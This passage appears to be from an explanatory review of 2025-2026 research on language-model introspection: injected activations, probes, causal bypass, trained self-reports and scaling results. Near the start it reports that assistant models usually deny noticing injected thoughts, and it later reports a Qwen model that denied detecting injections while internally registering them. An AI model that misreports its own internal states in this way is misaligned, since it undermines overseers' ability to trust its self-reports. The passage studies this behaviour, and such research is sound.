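The text-prediction model couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. The assistant could, but it usually denied noticing anything. Macar and colleagues suspect that assistants learn to deny having thoughts while learning to refuse requests. That would explain why detection rose so much when the researchers removed the assistant's tendency to refuse.

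They tested each stage of training in another model, OLMo, and traced the ability to preference training, in which a model learns to favor one of two responses over the other. Training the model only to imitate the preferred responses didn't produce it. Preference training on any single type of data worked to some extent, so the ability doesn't seem to depend on particular examples.

Macar and colleagues also identified part of the mechanism. One group of features responds to disturbances in the activations, with different concepts triggering different features. When active, these features suppress another group that otherwise produces the answer "no". This mechanism is more complicated than a general bias toward "yes", but it could still be a fairly simple anomaly detector.

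Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a model doesn't need preference training just to locate a disturbance in its activations. They altered OLMo's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one, so a random guess would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, to answer the same question.

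| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before any training | 37.2% | Not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The base model could therefore report where the disturbance was, although it had no training as an assistant. But the researchers chose a very favorable setting, with an injection four times as large as normal activations, right after the network's first block. That may be closer to garbling the words than to planting a thought. When they injected six blocks later, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

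The network in the top row has random weights, so it can't have learned a self-model, yet a probe could still find the disturbance much more often than chance. Information about a network's state spreads through its activations automatically, whether or not the network uses it, so a probe's success isn't enough to show that a network has a self-model.

A model may also have more information about itself than it reports. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had detected an injected concept even when it denied one. Showing the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's responses then carried 1.05 bits about which of nine concepts had been injected, out of a possible 3.17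 (log₂ 9).

This suggests that the model detects some of the content as well as the disturbance. Lederman and Mahowald question that interpretation because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it even without introspection.

### Training models to report on themselves

Developers can also train self-knowledge directly, but a model's accurate reports don't guarantee that it has privileged access to its internal states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim et al., 2026) trained language models to report internal values such as a single neuron's activation or the attention weight on a word. A model that reports its attention weights has a simple, trained attention schema.

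On ordinary text, the reports closely followed the true values. But when the researchers overwrote a value while the model was running, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for values in the later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other cues, a problem known as causal bypass.

Adding overwritten values to the training fixed most of this and made the models' reports on normal values more accurate for unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. But the models couldn't report on neurons or layers that weren't in their training, so they hadn't learned a general ability to inspect themselves.

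Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) got a more general result in *Introspective Coupling*, with questions about behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The training labels were based on the model's behavior before this training, but its behavior shifted somewhat as it learned. When the old and new behavior differed, the model's predictions matched the new behavior in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three sets of tasks, so it was doing more than repeating the labels it had learned.

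Changes to the activations that affected the model's answers also tended to affect its predictions about those answers, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests the answers and predictions share much of the same computation. But the method worked only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its behavior close to the original. Without that constraint, its predictions fitted its old behavior better than its new one.

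Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior. The models got better at predicting the particular behavior in the records, but the training also changed that behavior, and the improvement didn't transfer broadly. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning and found some transfer to new tasks, but tests across models suggested that the gains didn't consistently come from privileged access.

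### Does self-knowledge grow with capability?

Among small models, larger ones seem better at noticing injections. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama models which of five sentences had an injection. At the best layer and injection strength, the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, the 3-billion-parameter model reached about 65%, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached about 88%.

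They asked for a location because yes-or-no answers were useless for models this small. In the 8-billion-parameter model, an injection raised the chance of answering "yes" to "Did you detect an injected thought?" no more than it did for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

Even the location results depend heavily on the layer and strength used. In a version with ten sentences, where guessing would score 10%, the three models averaged 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8% across a range of layers and strengths. A model that is excellent at its best setting can therefore be barely better than chance overall.

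Among the Claude models that Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. But performance didn't closely follow capability among the others, and their training as assistants strongly affected it. All of these models came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

Larger models are not clearly better at predicting their own behavior. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were better than smaller models at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at recognizing which tendencies were their own. When Zeng and colleagues asked models whether a change to the prompt would change their answer, some smaller models showed more skill than several of the strongest ones.

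### Does self-knowledge help a model learn?

No one seems to have tested directly whether introspection helps a language model learn other things. In the closest experiment, Hahami and colleagues trained models to locate injections and then gave them two general tests. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and Winogrande tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. The table shows results for the version of the training that worked best for locating injections.

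| Llama model | Injections located (guessing scores 10%) | MMLU | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, before | 9.6% | 49.1% | 60.4% |
| 1 billion parameters, after | 60.6% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, before | 16.8% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, after | 28.3% | 67.7% | 74.0% |

The smaller model became six times as good at locating injections, but its knowledge scores fell slightly and its common-sense scores hardly changed. The larger model showed the same pattern. Hahami and colleagues ran the knowledge and common-sense tests to check that the training did no harm. It did little harm to the versions in the table, but the results show no sign of a general benefit either.

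Even the benefit for other kinds of introspection is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues report that the smaller model also improved at judging which of two injections was stronger, without training on that task. Its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to as much as 52.2%, but guessing would score 50%. At its best setting, it reached 100%.

These tests also measured what the models knew rather than how quickly they could learn something new. In the MAPR experiments, models got better at mathematical reasoning after learning to predict their own results, but the experiments didn't establish that self-prediction in particular caused the improvement.

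One result links privileged access to faster learning. Atkinson and colleagues describe work by Belinda Li and colleagues (2025), who found that a model needs much less data to learn to explain itself than to learn to explain another model. It doesn't follow that this self-knowledge helps the model learn other things faster, such as mathematics or a new language.

Atkinson and colleagues' training results count against the idea that a model needs this knowledge to learn a task. The ability to report faithfully on decisions lagged far behind the ability to make them well, then appeared suddenly. If models developed self-knowledge because it makes learning more efficient, we might expect it to appear earlier. But a model may have useful information about itself long before it can put that information into words, as the hidden signals in Qwen suggest, so the evidence isn't decisive.

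Macar and colleagues' work makes a more direct test possible. In one copy of a model, researchers could disable the features that detect disturbances. In a second copy, they could disable unrelated features that matter equally to ordinary performance. Both copies would then train on the same new tasks with those features still disabled. If the first copy needed more examples than the second, that would mean the detection features help the model learn. If both learned equally fast, this form of introspection would probably be a by-product of training.
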